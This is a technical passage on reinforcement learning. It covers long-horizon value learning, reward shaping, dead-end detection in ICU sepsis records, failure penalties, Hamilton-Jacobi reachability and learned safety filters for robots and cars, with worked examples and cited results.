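Even far more data may not be enough if the reward is far away. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested methods that learn from fixed records, using datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. Many methods stopped improving well short of solving the tasks. The proposed cause was the long horizon, the number of steps between an action and its eventual reward, because methods that shortened it made much better use of the additional data.

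The reason is bootstrapping. With one-step updates, the value of a state 1,000 steps from the goal depends on a chain of 1,000 estimates. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) bounds the total error at De for a chain of D links that each add an error of at most e. Updates that each span ten steps would cut the chain to 100 links and, if e stays the same, reduce the bound by a factor of ten.

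One way to do this is to let the critic judge a whole sequence of h actions, called a chunk. Its target is

Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₕ + γʰQ(Sₜ₊ₕ, next chunk)

*Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) shows that with chunks of h actions, the accumulated error grows with 1/(1 − γʰ) instead of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, chunks of five actions reduce this factor from 100 to about 20.

But an agent that commits to five actions can't react if the second one goes wrong. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) finds that fixed-length updates make learning more stable on long tasks but obscure important short-range decisions, which can leave the agent stuck with a poor policy. It therefore combines segments of different lengths.

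The order of the updates also matters. In the slippery corridor, updating C before B and B before A brought the Goal's effect to all three cells in one sweep. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to estimates of the distance between a state and a goal. It updates short distances first, then the longer ones that depend on them. In a test environment with known distances, the benefit over random order increased with the horizon. That environment was built to make the errors measurable, so the result is better evidence of the cause of the problem than of how much a real robot would gain.

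### Improving robot policies with a value function

Many robot policies start as large networks that learn from recorded human demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Imitation alone doesn't distinguish the robot's good actions from its bad ones, but a value function can. The company Physical Intelligence used one in 2025 to train its model π*0.6. The value function estimated how many steps remained until the task was done, and the policy learned which recorded actions had gone better than expected. The company reported more than twice as many successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks.

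Another method, EXPO, leaves most of the policy to imitation. It draws several actions from the imitating policy, makes a small learned change to each and takes whichever original or changed action has the highest Q. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to train Q, as well as the policy, on demonstrations before the robot starts to practise. They used six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as lifting a block and fitting a nut onto a peg. All runs started from the same pretrained policy, with either a pretrained critic or one with random weights.

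Pretraining the critic brought little or no improvement, and in several tasks it made learning worse. Any early lead disappeared with practice. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained critic having learned the values of the wrong policy. The corridor is an extreme case of the same problem, since exact values for "always left" are a poor starting point for an agent that is about to learn "always right". In the robot tasks the difference was smaller, but it remained even when the imitating policy succeeded almost every time. Three ways of pushing the critic towards better actions before practice began didn't help either.

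The demonstrations also contained too little variety. If a policy nearly always does the same thing in a given state, its records don't show what other actions would have led to, so the critic barely learns to tell the actions apart. Dong and colleagues therefore trained several policies on the same demonstrations, let each of them act, and put all the results in the replay memory. This raised performance by 26% on average compared with ordinary pretraining. Five additional policies worked best when the total amount of data was held fixed. The experiments used small policies and three runs per setting, and it is not yet known whether the result holds for the large models on real robots.

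### Learned update rules

People designed every update rule described so far. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) instead used a program to search for one, and the program discovered a form of bootstrapping by itself. The search used only toy environments, but agents trained with the resulting rule also learned to play Atari games, though not as well as the best methods.

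A much larger version followed in *Nature* five years later. The project page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes a "meta-network" that takes an agent's predictions and rewards and computes the loss from which the agent learns. Some of these predictions have no meaning fixed in advance. The meta-network, and therefore the learning rule, is random at first. Hundreds of agents then use this rule in different environments, and the program adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have improved their performance.

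A rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked well in two other collections of environments, without further changes. A second rule, discovered on all three collections, was competitive with or better than the best existing methods on several benchmarks. The rules improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied. Some of the free predictions signalled large rewards some way ahead, or how random the agent's policy was about to become. A value function adds up all future rewards in one number, so it can't provide either of these separately.

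## What zero and negative values say about danger

A state can have a high value and still carry a serious risk, or have a negative value and be safe. In the pole balancer of 1983, negative predictions marked danger only because the one nonzero reward was a penalty for falling. With most other rewards, we can't tell much from the sign of a value until we know how the designer set the reward scale.

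### Subtracting the same amount from every reward

In a continuing task with γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every return by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, whatever the agent does. A state that was worth 4 is now worth −6, although it is no more dangerous than before. All action values also fall by 10, so a greedy agent makes the same choices.

In an episodic task, adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy, because the total added depends on how long the episode lasts. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the slippery corridor, A is worth −2.52 under "always right" and −2.12 under a policy that goes left in A, towards the Pit, and right everywhere else. The second policy is now the best one, and from A it ends in the Pit 84% of the time, compared with 25% under "always right". It becomes the best policy once we subtract more than about 0.72 from each reward.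 Adding a positive constant favours longer episodes. If we add more than about 0.15 to every reward, an agent in C does better to turn away from the Goal and keep collecting rewards.

The difference arises because terminal states give a reward of zero forever. If we also subtracted 1 from those rewards, Pit and Goal would each be worth −10, and "always right" would still be the best policy.

Designers of simulated walking robots often add an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step before the robot falls. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) removed this bonus from three standard tasks so that the ordinary reward would not already encode the safety goal.

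### The shaping theorem

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which additional rewards never change the best policy. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, with Φ = 0 for terminal states. Each move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, these extra rewards cancel except for −Φ(s₀). The first adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Every action value in s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the optimal policies stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy for some transition probabilities and original rewards.

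Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the extra rewards must add up to zero around any cycle. The bonus of 0.5 for entering B in the first section's example broke this rule because the agent could leave B without a penalty and enter it again. A potential of 0.5 in B and zero elsewhere would add 0.45 to the reward for entering B and subtract 0.5 from the reward for leaving.

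Subtracting 1 from every reward in a continuing task is a special case of potential-based shaping. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a potential of Φ = 10 in every state, the shaping term is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. In an episodic task, the last step would have to subtract 10, because the terminal state's potential is zero.

The theorem lets a designer give a state any value. If Φ equals V∗, then A, B and C are each worth 0. If Φ is V∗ + 5 in those three cells, each is worth −5. "Always right" is the best policy in both versions, and the agent falls into the Pit just as often.

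### Positive and zero values in dangerous states

Even with the original rewards, a positive value does not mean that a state is safe. Under "always right", A is worth +0.325, yet an agent that starts there ends in the Pit 24.7% of the time, and no other policy does better. If we write the value with the size of the Pit penalty left open, we get

V(A) = 0.560 − 0.235 × penalty

The 0.235 is the 24.7% chance of falling, slightly reduced by discounting. The value turns negative when the penalty exceeds about 2.38. The chance of falling is therefore the same at a penalty of 2, where the value is positive, as at a penalty of 3, where it is negative.

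A value of zero is even harder to interpret. The Pit and the Goal are both worth 0 because they are terminal. For an agent that tosses a coin in every cell, B is worth 0 because a 50% chance of the Pit balances a 50% chance of the Goal. A cell may also have a value of 0 just because the agent has never entered it, as with the pole balancer's regions. A perfectly safe, sealed room in which nothing ever happens would also be worth 0.

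### A value function for bad endings only

If the reward measures only the bad ending, the values can be read as measures of danger. A dead end is a state from which no policy can avoid failure, though the failure has not happened yet. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that has not hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) studied how such states hinder exploration, since an agent may go on acting for many steps after failure becomes unavoidable. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) developed the idea into dead-end discovery, a method for learning from old records.

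The reward is −1 for a bad ending and 0 for everything else, and γ is 1. Every complete run then has a return of −1 or 0, so the value of a state is minus the probability of a bad ending. The optimal value is minus the lowest such probability that any policy can achieve. It equals −1 exactly when the state is a dead end, because an average of −1s and 0s can be −1 only if every run ends badly.

In the corridor, these values are −0.247 for A, −0.059 for B and −0.012 for C, so none of the cells is a dead end. The method does not discount, because discounting would make a dead end far from the Pit look safer than it is. If the Pit lay at the bottom of a ten-step slide, every cell of the slide would be worth −1 without discounting. With γ = 0.9, the top would be worth only −0.387, as if the agent still had a good chance of escaping.

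The method also needs the values of the best policy for avoiding failure, not those of the policy the agent is following. An agent in C ends in the Pit 75.3% of the time under "always left", but only 1.2% of the time under the best policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) identifies this flaw in an earlier method, which judged danger by the values of the task policy. That method could mistake safe states for dead ends, especially states the agent had rarely explored.

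For a single action, Fatemi and colleagues split the risk into three probabilities:

−Q∗(s, a) = P(next state is a dead end) + P(bad ending on this step) + P(bad ending later, despite the best possible actions)

Going left in A has a risk of 0 + 0.8 + 0.012 = 0.812. Under the proposed rule, a policy should choose an action with a probability of at most 1 + Q∗(s, a), which is 18.8% for going left in A and 75.3% for going right. These limits add up to only 94%, so no policy can satisfy both. The rule is more useful when there are many actions and some are much safer than others.

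A second value function is based on a reward of +1 for a good ending and 0 otherwise. A dead end has a value of 0, and a state from which some policy is certain to succeed has a value of 1. If every episode is sure to end either well or badly, the second value equals the first plus 1, so it adds no information when both are exact. But two separately trained networks make different errors, so the second can serve as a check on the first.

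### Looking for dead ends in hospital records

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to records from one Boston hospital of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. Each four-hour step included 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments. Each treatment combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network summarised the patient's history as a state, and two others learned the two value functions. The test group had 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died.

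The networks raised a flag when both values fell below a threshold:

| Flag | Bad-ending value | Good-ending value |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | −0.15 | 0.85 |
| Red | −0.25 | 0.75 |

These thresholds are far from the −1 and 0 that define a dead end. Fatemi and colleagues chose the red thresholds because they gave the fewest false alarms and missed cases. To flag a state, they used the median value over the 25 treatments instead of the highest, since the highest might be an estimation error. A red flag therefore means that most treatments looked risky, not that every treatment would fail.

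The method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. About a third of the patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. In 151 patients with enough data before and after their first flag, the estimates began to fall four to eight hours before that flag. Until then, survivors and patients who died had looked much alike. The treatments they received also scored well below the five that the networks rated safest.

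Some of the other results are weaker. Fatemi and colleagues report that 2.7% of the patients who died had entered an unavoidable dead end up to 48 hours earlier, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. If both percentages refer to the whole test group, about eight patients who died and five who survived were flagged. The survivors can't have been in dead ends, so a flag indicates high risk rather than certain death. Only 13.9% of the patients who died had a red flag throughout their last eight hours.

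A dead end is a state from which no treatment can rescue the patient, but hospital records show only the treatments doctors chose, so the networks have to extrapolate to all others. Doctors also give stronger treatments to sicker patients, sometimes for reasons that the record omits, so a drug can look dangerous because of who received it. The recorded "deaths" include cases in which a patient asked for treatment to stop, and these don't prove that nothing could have helped. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method at a second hospital or ask clinicians to review its warnings, and they say that nobody should use it alone to withhold care.

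Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the mean makes the original method too optimistic. They learned the whole distribution of returns and used the average of its worst part, for example the worst 10%. They also added a penalty that lowers the values of treatments missing from the data. On 6,188 patients from a newer database, they measured how well each method separated patients who died from survivors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

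| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return (original method) | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Worst part of the distribution | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Either change alone brought most of the improvement. Warnings came about ten hours earlier on average, but they came earlier for survivors too.

The new measure also makes −1 ambiguous. In cell A, the worst 10% of runs all end in the Pit, so A scores −1 even though the agent escapes three times out of four. The measure is better for early warning but worse for identifying dead ends. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments, and nobody has validated the system for use with patients.

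Any method that learns from records also needs a threshold for how much evidence is enough to treat a state as safe. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests different thresholds in simulation. For a drone flying in circles, raising the threshold from 0.005 to 0.2 greatly reduced safety violations but also lowered the reward. At 0.3, violations rose again and the reward fell further.

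### How large a penalty must be

Most designers subtract a penalty for failure from the task's reward rather than train a separate value function for danger, and they usually choose the penalty's size by trial and error. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) examine when this guarantees safety. The safe set contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. They prove that there is always a finite penalty above which every optimal policy that starts in the safe set stays there. Those policies also get as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, because these policies don't incur it.

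The proof compares the best case outside the safe set with the worst case inside it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the lowest value of any safe state is 0, γ = 0.9, and an agent that leaves the safe set fails within five steps. Once outside, the agent can collect at most 1 per step before it pays the penalty p, so its value is at most

1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁵ − 0.9⁵p = 4.686 − 0.590p

The step out of the safe set may itself earn 1, while staying inside is worth at least 0. Leaving is therefore always the worse choice if 1 + 0.9(4.686 − 0.590p) is below 0, which requires p to exceed 9.8. The same calculation gives these sufficient penalties for other cases:

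| Failure comes within | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| 20 steps | 82 | 24.5 |
| 50 steps | 2,150 | 68 |

The penalty has to grow so fast because discounting shrinks its effect on the value of the decision that caused the failure. After 50 steps at γ = 0.9, only half a percent of it is left. A designer can raise γ, but this also changes the task and can backfire if safe states have negative rewards. It also helps to penalise the earliest sign of an unavoidable failure. For example, a designer can penalise a robot when it goes over the edge of a shelf rather than when it hits the ground.

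Thomas and colleagues derived a simpler formula for a penalty given on every step after a failure. With the same rewards and γ = 0.9, the penalty must exceed 0.69 per step if failure comes within 5 steps and 193 per step if it comes within 50. The discounted totals are about 6.9 and 1,930, close to the one-off penalties in the table.

Very large penalties can make learning unstable and discourage exploration. Some programs can't represent them. The Atari version of DQN, for example, replaces any reward below −1 with −1, so raising a penalty from 1 to 2,150 would have no effect.

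### What the penalty theorem assumes

Massiani and colleagues assume that each action has only one possible outcome, that every path outside the safe set fails within some fixed number of steps, and that the values are exact. Whether any finite penalty works with neural networks is an open question.

The slippery corridor does not meet the first assumption. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines the safe set for random outcomes as the states from which a policy can avoid failure with probability one. In the corridor this set is empty, since an agent can slip all the way from C to the Pit. A penalty of 100 lowers A's value to −22.9 but does not change the policy or the 24.7% risk.

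Even when the theorem applies, zero may be the wrong dividing line between safe and unsafe states. Massiani and colleagues computed values for a simplified satellite that must not crash or drift out of radio range. When the only nonzero reward was a penalty for failure, any penalty was large enough, and the safe states were exactly those with a value of at least 0. Rewarding the satellite for being near its target height, regardless of speed, raised the necessary penalty to 111, but zero remained a valid dividing line. Subtracting reward for high speed and thruster use raised the necessary failure penalty to 136 and moved the line to about −4.5, leaving many safe states with negative values.

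A finite penalty for dead ends can make a state that might still lead to the goal look worse than a dead end. Suppose a dead end carries a penalty of 100, and another state has only one action, which carries a penalty of 11 and leads to a dead end 90% of the time and to the goal otherwise. The expected total penalty from that state is 11 + 0.9 × 100 = 101. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) describes this paradox and argues that raising the dead-end penalty doesn't solve the problem in general, since for any penalty there can be a state of this kind.

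### When a small risk is acceptable

Penalties work poorly when the designer wants to allow some risk but not too much. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or take an action that earns a reward and leads to failure. The only choice is the probability θ of taking the risky action. With γ = 0.1, the discounted reward and the discounted risk are both 0.1θ. If the discounted risk must not exceed 0.01, the best choice is θ = 0.1.

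If a penalty p replaces the limit, the agent maximises 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p). The best choice is θ = 1, which means always taking the risk, when p is below 10, and θ = 0 when p is above 10. When p is exactly 10, every θ gives the same result, so an algorithm could return the right policy, a needlessly cautious one or one that always fails.

A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a cost as well as a reward and limits the expected cost directly. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay under the limit. The best policy may have to be random, as in this example, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. If the model is known, a linear program finds the solution. Without a model, many algorithms penalize cost, raising the penalty while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it while the agent is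 below. With the right penalty, at least one correct policy maximizes the penalized return, but policies that exceed the limit may do equally well, so the algorithm must still check the cost.

Keeping the two totals separate also makes them easier to interpret. For cell A under "always right", the expected return without the Pit penalty is 0.560, and the risk of the Pit is 24.7%. A designer who set the risk limit at 20% would learn that no policy starting from A can meet it.

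### Values of minus infinity

If no risk is acceptable, a designer can make the penalty infinite. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, score every step as 0 if it causes no damage and as −∞ if it does. They keep these scores apart from the ordinary rewards in a "barrier function" B, whose optimal version satisfies its own Bellman equation:

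B∗(s, a) = E[score + maxₐ′ B∗(s′, a′)]

B∗ can only be 0 or −∞. A value of 0 means that after taking the action, the agent can follow some policy that never causes damage. A value of −∞ means that every policy from then on has some chance of causing damage, however small. This standard is much stricter than the one in dead-end discovery, where −1 means that a bad ending is certain. Once the agent knows B∗, it can use an ordinary method such as Q-learning to choose among the actions with a value of 0.

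The program starts with all entries at 0 and changes one to −∞ when the action causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already at −∞. An entry never changes back, and the program never rules out a safe action. Castellano and colleagues could therefore prove that it finds every unsafe action after a finite expected number of samples. Their bound is about 144,000 samples for 100 states with four actions each, when the smallest transition probability is 0.1 and damage appears within five steps. The agent has no model, so it has to cause some damage to learn. The researchers also describe a version that tolerates a fixed number of damaging events per run, by including the number still allowed in the state.

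*The Weakest Link* (2026) reaches a similar result by letting a finite penalty grow without limit. If the best policy's value stays finite, that policy has zero probability of violating the constraint. If no policy can meet the constraint, as in the slippery corridor, every value goes to −∞. From B, "always right" ends in the Pit 6% of the time and "always left" 94%, but both policies are worth −∞, so the values don't show which is safer.

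## Value functions built to mark unsafe regions

Control engineers use a value function whose sign does mark danger. Their method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, takes its name from the differential equation that describes it in continuous time. It drops the sum of rewards and keeps only the worst moment of a run. The designer supplies a safety margin h(s), which is negative if the state is already a failure and zero or positive otherwise. For a robot arm, h could be the distance to the nearest obstacle, with overlap counted as negative. The safety value is the smallest margin on the path ahead when the agent acts to keep that smallest margin as large as possible:

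V(s) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of h(sₜ)

If V(s) is negative, every policy eventually leads to failure, so the state is a failure or a dead end. If V(s) is zero or positive, some policy avoids failure forever, so the state is in the safe set.

Here a negative value means the state is unsafe. Many papers use the opposite sign, including the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024), so it's worth checking the convention before comparing values between papers.

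The smallest margin on a path occurs either now or later, which gives a Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{h(s), maxₐ V(s′)}

where s′ is the state that action a leads to.

### A braking car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If the wall is h metres away, the safety value is h − 40.

| Distance to wall | h | Safety value | Result of full braking |
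|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | +50 | +10 | Stops 10 m short |
| 40 m | +40 | 0 | Stops at the wall |
| 30 m | +30 | −10 | Hits the wall at 10 m/s, two seconds later |

At 30 m the car hasn't hit anything, and h is comfortably positive, but a crash is certain. (The −10 assumes that the car could drive on through the wall, in which case it would stop 10 m beyond it.)

While the car brakes fully, its distance to the wall and its stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the safety value, which is the difference between them, stays constant. If it coasts at 20 m/s instead, the value falls by 20 m every second. At that speed the car needs 40 m to stop, so a driver 50 m from the wall has half a second to start braking.

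Doubling h in every state doubles the safety values but doesn't move the border, so the designer doesn't have to find the right size for a penalty. Subtracting 5 from h does move the border, because coming within 5 m of the wall then counts as a failure.

The equation above assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. For uncertain outcomes, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which an opponent chooses the worst possible disturbance. In the slippery corridor, let h be −1 in the Pit and the number of cells from the Pit everywhere else. On a dry floor, A, B and C have safety values of 1, 2 and 3. On the slippery floor, the opponent can turn every move into a step left, so all three have a value of −1. Like the values of minus infinity, these don't distinguish the 24.7% risk in A from the 1.2% risk in C. Ganai and colleagues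 warn that planning for the worst case can be too conservative.

### From grids to learning

If the state has few dimensions, a computer can solve the equation on a grid. The car needs only two, distance and speed. But grids soon become too large as dimensions are added, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. With 100 levels per dimension and four bytes per entry, a six-dimensional grid takes four terabytes and a seven-dimensional grid takes 400. Ganai and colleagues report that engineers have used the grid method in practice on systems with at most six dimensions.

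Q-learning and actor-critic methods don't need a grid, but the equation as it stands doesn't suit them. If a car is parked 50 m from the wall with its engine off, its next state is the same as its current one, and the equation becomes V = min{50, V}. Every number up to 50 satisfies this, so if the program's first estimate is −10, no update will correct it.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem by adding a discount factor:

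V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{h(s), maxₐ V(s′)}

We can read γ as the probability that the run continues. If the run ends, only the current margin counts. With γ = 0.9, the parked car's equation is V = 5 + 0.9 min{50, V}, and its only solution is 50. In general, the update is a contraction, like a sweep of value iteration, because taking the minimum with h(s) doesn't enlarge differences either.

For Q-learning, the target after a step from s to s′ is (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{h(s), maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)}. Fisac and colleagues checked the results against known solutions and then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions.

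### What discounting does to the border

Discounting moves the border. The following table shows the discounted values for the car at 20 m/s, with time steps of 0.1 seconds.

| γ | Value at 50 m | Value at 30 m | Distance where the value is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36.2 | 16.2 | 13.8 m |
| 0.99 | 15.0 | −5.0 | 35.0 m |
| 0.999 | 10.5 | −9.5 | 39.5 m |
| No discounting | 10 | −10 | 40 m |

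The discounted value is too high because it averages in the car's large margins before the crash. A car 37 m from the wall can't stop in time, but its value is still positive at γ = 0.99. Researchers therefore often raise γ towards 1 during training.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, use a discount that doesn't move the border between safe and doomed states. They multiply each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time, which can't change the margin's sign, and they prove that the corresponding update is still a contraction. If there is no time limit, however, every state from which the car can stop has a value of exactly 0, because the factor shrinks its remaining margin towards zero. The value still separates safe states from doomed ones, but it no longer shows how much room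 a safe car has left.

Slow learning can do more damage than the discount. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, learned safety values for a humanoid robot with a fixed walking policy. These values predict whether that policy will fail, even if a better one could recover. The standard method learns from one step at a time, so news of a fall spreads backwards slowly. Chen and colleagues instead used the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, often dozens, in the spirit of TD(λ). They then measured how often each method rated a state as safe when the robot later failed:

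| Task | Standard method | λ-Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Balance on flat ground, simulated | 49% | 0.2% |
| Balance on rough ground, simulated | 60% | 6.5% |
| Avoiding moving obstacles, simulated | 60% | 6.1% |
| Balance when pushed, real robot | 45% | 20% |
| Avoiding thrown balls, real robot | 72% | 31% |

In simulation, one-step updates did almost as badly without the standard discount as with it, which suggests that the slow spread of information was the main problem. The real robot used values learned in simulation. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors made long predictions less reliable.

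### Reaching a goal without failing on the way

A robot can often stay safe by doing nothing. In a reach-avoid problem, the agent must reach a target and avoid failure until it gets there. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the discounted method to such problems. They add a second margin, l(s), which is zero or positive inside the target and negative outside it. With the signs used here, the undiscounted equation is

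V(s) = min{h(s), max{l(s), maxₐ V(s′)}}

The inner maximum covers reaching the target now or later, and the outer minimum accounts for any failure on the way. The value is zero or positive if the agent can reach the target without failing first.

The reach-avoid value doesn't depend on what happens after the agent reaches the target. The car 30 m from the wall can't avoid crashing, but if its target is a line 10 m ahead, it will cross the line before it crashes, so its reach-avoid value is positive. A designer who also wants the agent to be safe afterwards has to choose a target where it can remain safe, such as a standstill.

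The discounted version is

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{h(s), l(s)} + γ min{h(s), max{l(s), maxₐ V(s′)}}

A run that ends early counts as a success only if the agent is already in the target. Discounting therefore makes reach-avoid values too cautious, although it makes pure safety values too optimistic. Hsu and colleagues proved that the set of states whose discounted values indicate success never extends beyond the true set, and grows towards it as γ approaches 1.

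They also compared the method with ordinary Q-learning, which received a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for failure. In a simple world with three obstacles, ordinary Q-learning did well only with a suitable penalty. In another world with two thin obstacles, ordinary Q-learning failed to steer around them when it started in the region they blocked, while the reach-avoid policy succeeded from almost everywhere that success was possible.

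*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a discounted value in which the agent receives a reward only when it first arrives safely at a set of base states. For a fixed policy, discounting doesn't change which states have a positive value. But when outcomes are random, as in the slippery corridor, a positive value means only that the policy has some chance of arriving safely.

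### Safety filters

A safety filter lets an agent use an ordinary task policy and overrides it only when necessary. At each step, it does the following:

1. Take the action a that the task policy proposes.
2. Compute Q(s, a), the smallest margin to expect if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible.
3. If Q(s, a) is at least ε, a small threshold, carry out a. Otherwise, carry out the action of a safe policy, which tries to make Q as high as possible.

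With exact values, this can keep the agent safe whatever action the task policy proposes. If the car's filter checks 25 times a second, the car travels 0.8 m between checks. With ε = 0, the filter would let the car coast until it was less than 40.8 m from the wall, then apply the brakes.

In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter for several two-armed robots. The same hand movement can be safe for one robot but make another hit something with its elbow, so the network receives a description of each robot's links and their speeds as well as colour and depth images. The margin h is the distance between an obstacle and the robot or anything it is holding. The critic and the safe policy learned through soft actor-critic, using the discounted safety target instead of the usual one.

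The simulated tests used five robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls. The researchers placed a box in the robot's path and gave the task planner no information about it. They trained each filter on four of the robots and tested it on all five.

| | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64.1% | 32.2% |
| Filter, robots used in training | 39.8% | 23.7% |
| Filter, new robot | 49.8% | 29.4% |

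Even on familiar robots, the filter reduced collisions by only about two-fifths. For one of the five robots, collisions rose from 51.6% to 56.0% when training had left that robot out. One possible reason for the remaining collisions is the discount factor of 0.9, which at 25 steps per second gives most of the weight to the next half second. The filter also took 73 milliseconds to compute each decision. A simulator can be paused during that time, but this is too slow for a real robot that needs a decision every 40 milliseconds.

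A second filter accepts the safety rule in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses a pretrained vision-language model to combine camera views, the robot's own state and a written rule, such as one naming an object to avoid. The critic can then give the same scene different values under different rules. When the filter rejects an action, it samples several alternatives and, from those that pass the check, takes the one closest to the original. In simulated tasks such as wiping a table, the filter reduced violations and worked to some extent with rules not used in training.

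Safety values can also guide the training of the task policy. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for cars swerving round obstacles on slippery roads. Its margin combines the distance to the obstacle with a measure of how close the car is to skidding, because a swerve that misses the obstacle may still end in a spin. The researchers learned the safety value from recordings of extreme driving and used it as a cost when training the policy. In simulation and with a real vehicle, the policy reached its goal more often than the comparison methods and kept larger safety margins.

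The safe actions in a state may form separate groups. A drone facing an obstacle can pass on the left or the right, but a policy that draws its action from a single normal distribution may average the two and steer the drone into the obstacle. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses a diffusion policy, which builds an action by gradually removing noise and can keep both routes. In safe states, the policy learns to maximize reward among the actions the safety critic rates as safe. In unsafe states, it learns to minimize the worst violation, regardless of reward.

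### Can anyone trust a learned border?

All these guarantees require the exact safety value, but a trained network only approximates it. An error of a few metres in the car's value could let the filter brake too late. The safe policy is an approximation too, so it may fail even when the filter switches to it in time. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, the network wrongly predicted that the learned policy would succeed in 6.6% and 7.9% of states for two simulated cars, and in 20% for a lunar lander.

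Hsu and colleagues propose treating the network as an "untrusted oracle". Before the agent takes an action, a simulator runs the learned policy from the state that would follow, and the agent may take the action only if that run succeeds. Where the simulator is accurate, this eliminates false predictions of success, because the agent relies on the simulated outcome instead of the network's prediction, but there is no such guarantee where the simulator is wrong.

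Testing can also give an upper bound on the risk of failure. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 states at random from the region that a filter rates as safe, and the safe policy avoids failure from all of them. The tester can then be 95% confident that the failure rate for states drawn this way is below 0.1%. Conformal prediction generalises this idea by using a predictor's past errors to set a margin for its next predictions. Its usual form requires that the order of the data doesn't matter, which isn't true of successive states in a run.

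*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) therefore uses a form of conformal inference that adapts as the agent moves. After each step, its filter, ACoFi, compares the critic's prediction with a target computed from the next camera image. If predictions have been too high more often than a chosen rate α, the filter requires a larger margin before it accepts the task policy's next action. After enough such errors, it rejects every proposed action until the error rate falls, so the long-run share of errors can't exceed α.

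They tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles using only camera images. Each run lasted 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Steps with a negative learned value | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54 | 1.0 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 0.8 |

ACoFi kept the car away from states the critic rated as unsafe, but the car reached far fewer goals with any of the filters. The theorem and the table concern the learned value, not actual collisions. If the critic consistently gives a high value to a dangerous state and the states after it, its predictions agree with each other and the filter has no error to correct. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee and don't claim the safe policy is actually safe.

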